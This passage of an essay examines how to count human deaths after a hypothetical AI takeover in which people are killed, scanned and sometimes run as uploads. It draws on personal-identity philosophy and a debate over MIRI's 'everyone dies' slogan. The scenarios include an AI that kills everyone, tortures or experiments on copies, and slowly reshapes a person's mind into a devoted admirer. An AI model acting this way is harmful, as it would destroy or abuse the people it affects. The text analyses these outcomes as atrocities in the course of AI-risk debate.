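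Slow changes are harder to judge. Chalmers thinks a person could survive a complete redesign of their mind if it happened one component at a time, with reasonable continuity at every stage. He has improvements in mind, but an AI could use the same method to turn Maria into a devoted admirer over 20 years without breaking continuity at any step. Greenblatt's rule avoids this result by requiring informed consent to extreme changes. That seems a better guide to whether she has been saved, even if some philosophers would say the admirer is still Maria.

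The AI might instead leave Maria's mind intact and treat her terribly. It could make a thousand copies of her, test a different drug or threat on each, and restart them whenever they stopped being useful. On Parfit's view, what matters in Maria's survival would continue in every copy, so she would have good reason to dread being scanned. One copy living happily elsewhere wouldn't make up for what happened to the others. An animalist would say that Maria died before any of this began and that the copies are other people, but they would suffer just as much unless uploads feel nothing.

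Finneron-Burns discusses a similar case in which the human species still exists but every human lives a wretched life. She says that humanity has ended in this case because nobody flourishes. It seems more natural, though, to say that an individual who is being tortured is alive and that death might have been better. Greenblatt's rule counts such people as dead, which stops a low death toll from hiding an atrocity. Reporting deaths and mistreated survivors separately would be clearer.

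### How the answers change the death count

Suppose an AI kills all 8.2 billion people, scans 6 billion of them and never runs 2 billion of the scans. It runs the other 4 billion once each. Of these uploads, 3 billion have lives the originals would accept, half a billion have minds the AI has altered beyond recognition, and half a billion keep their own minds but suffer horribly.

| Who counts as a survivor | Survivors | Dead |
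|---|---|---|
| Only people with living bodies | 0 | 8.2 billion |
| Running uploads with their own minds and acceptable lives | 3 billion | 5.2 billion |
| All running uploads with their own minds | 3.5 billion | 4.7 billion |
| The same, plus scans that the AI never runs | 5.5 billion | 2.7 billion |

The top row also applies for anybody who thinks that uploads feel nothing, or that they are conscious but new people. Both groups would say the AI has killed 8.2 billion people, but the second would add that it has created 4 billion new ones, some of whom badly need help.

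Someone who is unsure can take an average. A person might think it 70 percent likely that uploads are conscious, and 50 percent likely that a conscious upload is the original person. Each accurate upload then has a 35 percent chance of being a survivor. Using the second row's standard, the expected number of deaths is

8.2 − 0.35 × 3 ≈ 7.2 billion.

The true figure would be either 8.2 billion or 5.2 billion, and no amount of counting bodies or computers would reveal which.

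### Whether "everyone dies" is misleading

In 2024 MIRI published a plan for explaining the dangers of AI to governments and the public. MIRI wanted policymakers to understand that building misaligned superhuman systems "will kill everyone, including their children". In the discussion, Greenblatt objected that MIRI hadn't defended the word "everyone" against the best counterarguments. He thought it less than 50 percent likely that a takeover would kill literally all humans, and suggested saying that AI would "kill high fractions of humanity" instead.

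Greenblatt was mainly thinking of people who might go on living in their bodies. He accepted that "killing all of us" was a fair description if an AI physically killed everyone, scanned only some of them and sold the scans. But he thought the phrase would be very misleading if people had chosen to become uploads. He also wanted MIRI to give reasons for ruling out an AI that quickly revived everyone into a good life.

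Gretta Duleba, MIRI's communications manager, replied that she didn't expect audiences to find the idea of aliens buying brain scans "reassuring in any way". She thought discussing it would make MIRI sound strange for no benefit. Another commenter pointed out that MIRI's plan had specifically rejected advice to avoid sounding weird. The commenter said an organisation proud of its bluntness shouldn't leave out possibilities because it didn't trust its audience to think about them properly.

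One of Duleba's colleagues said MIRI would not be comfortable with the slogan if its staff thought an AI was likely to leave a few humans biologically alive. But the colleague didn't think the slogan would be false just because people could be rebuilt from stored information. The colleague gave about a 50 percent chance that an AI would keep no long-term record of anyone's brain. If it did keep records for trade, the colleague saw less than a 1 percent chance that aliens would buy them and that a flourishing human civilisation would result. Together, these figures imply less than a 0.5 percent chance of that outcome.

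Other commenters argued about how ordinary people would understand the claim. One thought most would see little difference between dying and becoming a brain scan that an AI might torture. Another replied that the difference matters a lot if humans might instead get "a solar system or two" and live decently there. A third suspected that one side was imagining data on a hard drive, while the other was imagining most people continuing to live on Earth under an AI's supervision.

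MIRI's wording is reasonable if the scans stay on a hard drive and few or none are ever run, because nearly everyone is then dead on any sensible way of counting. It is much less reasonable if the AI soon runs most of the scans and treats people well, because many philosophers would then say that most of humanity had survived. A speaker who expects every human body to die but isn't sure what would happen to the scans could say that AI might kill everyone and keep copies of some of them. Listeners could then decide for themselves whether the copies are any comfort.
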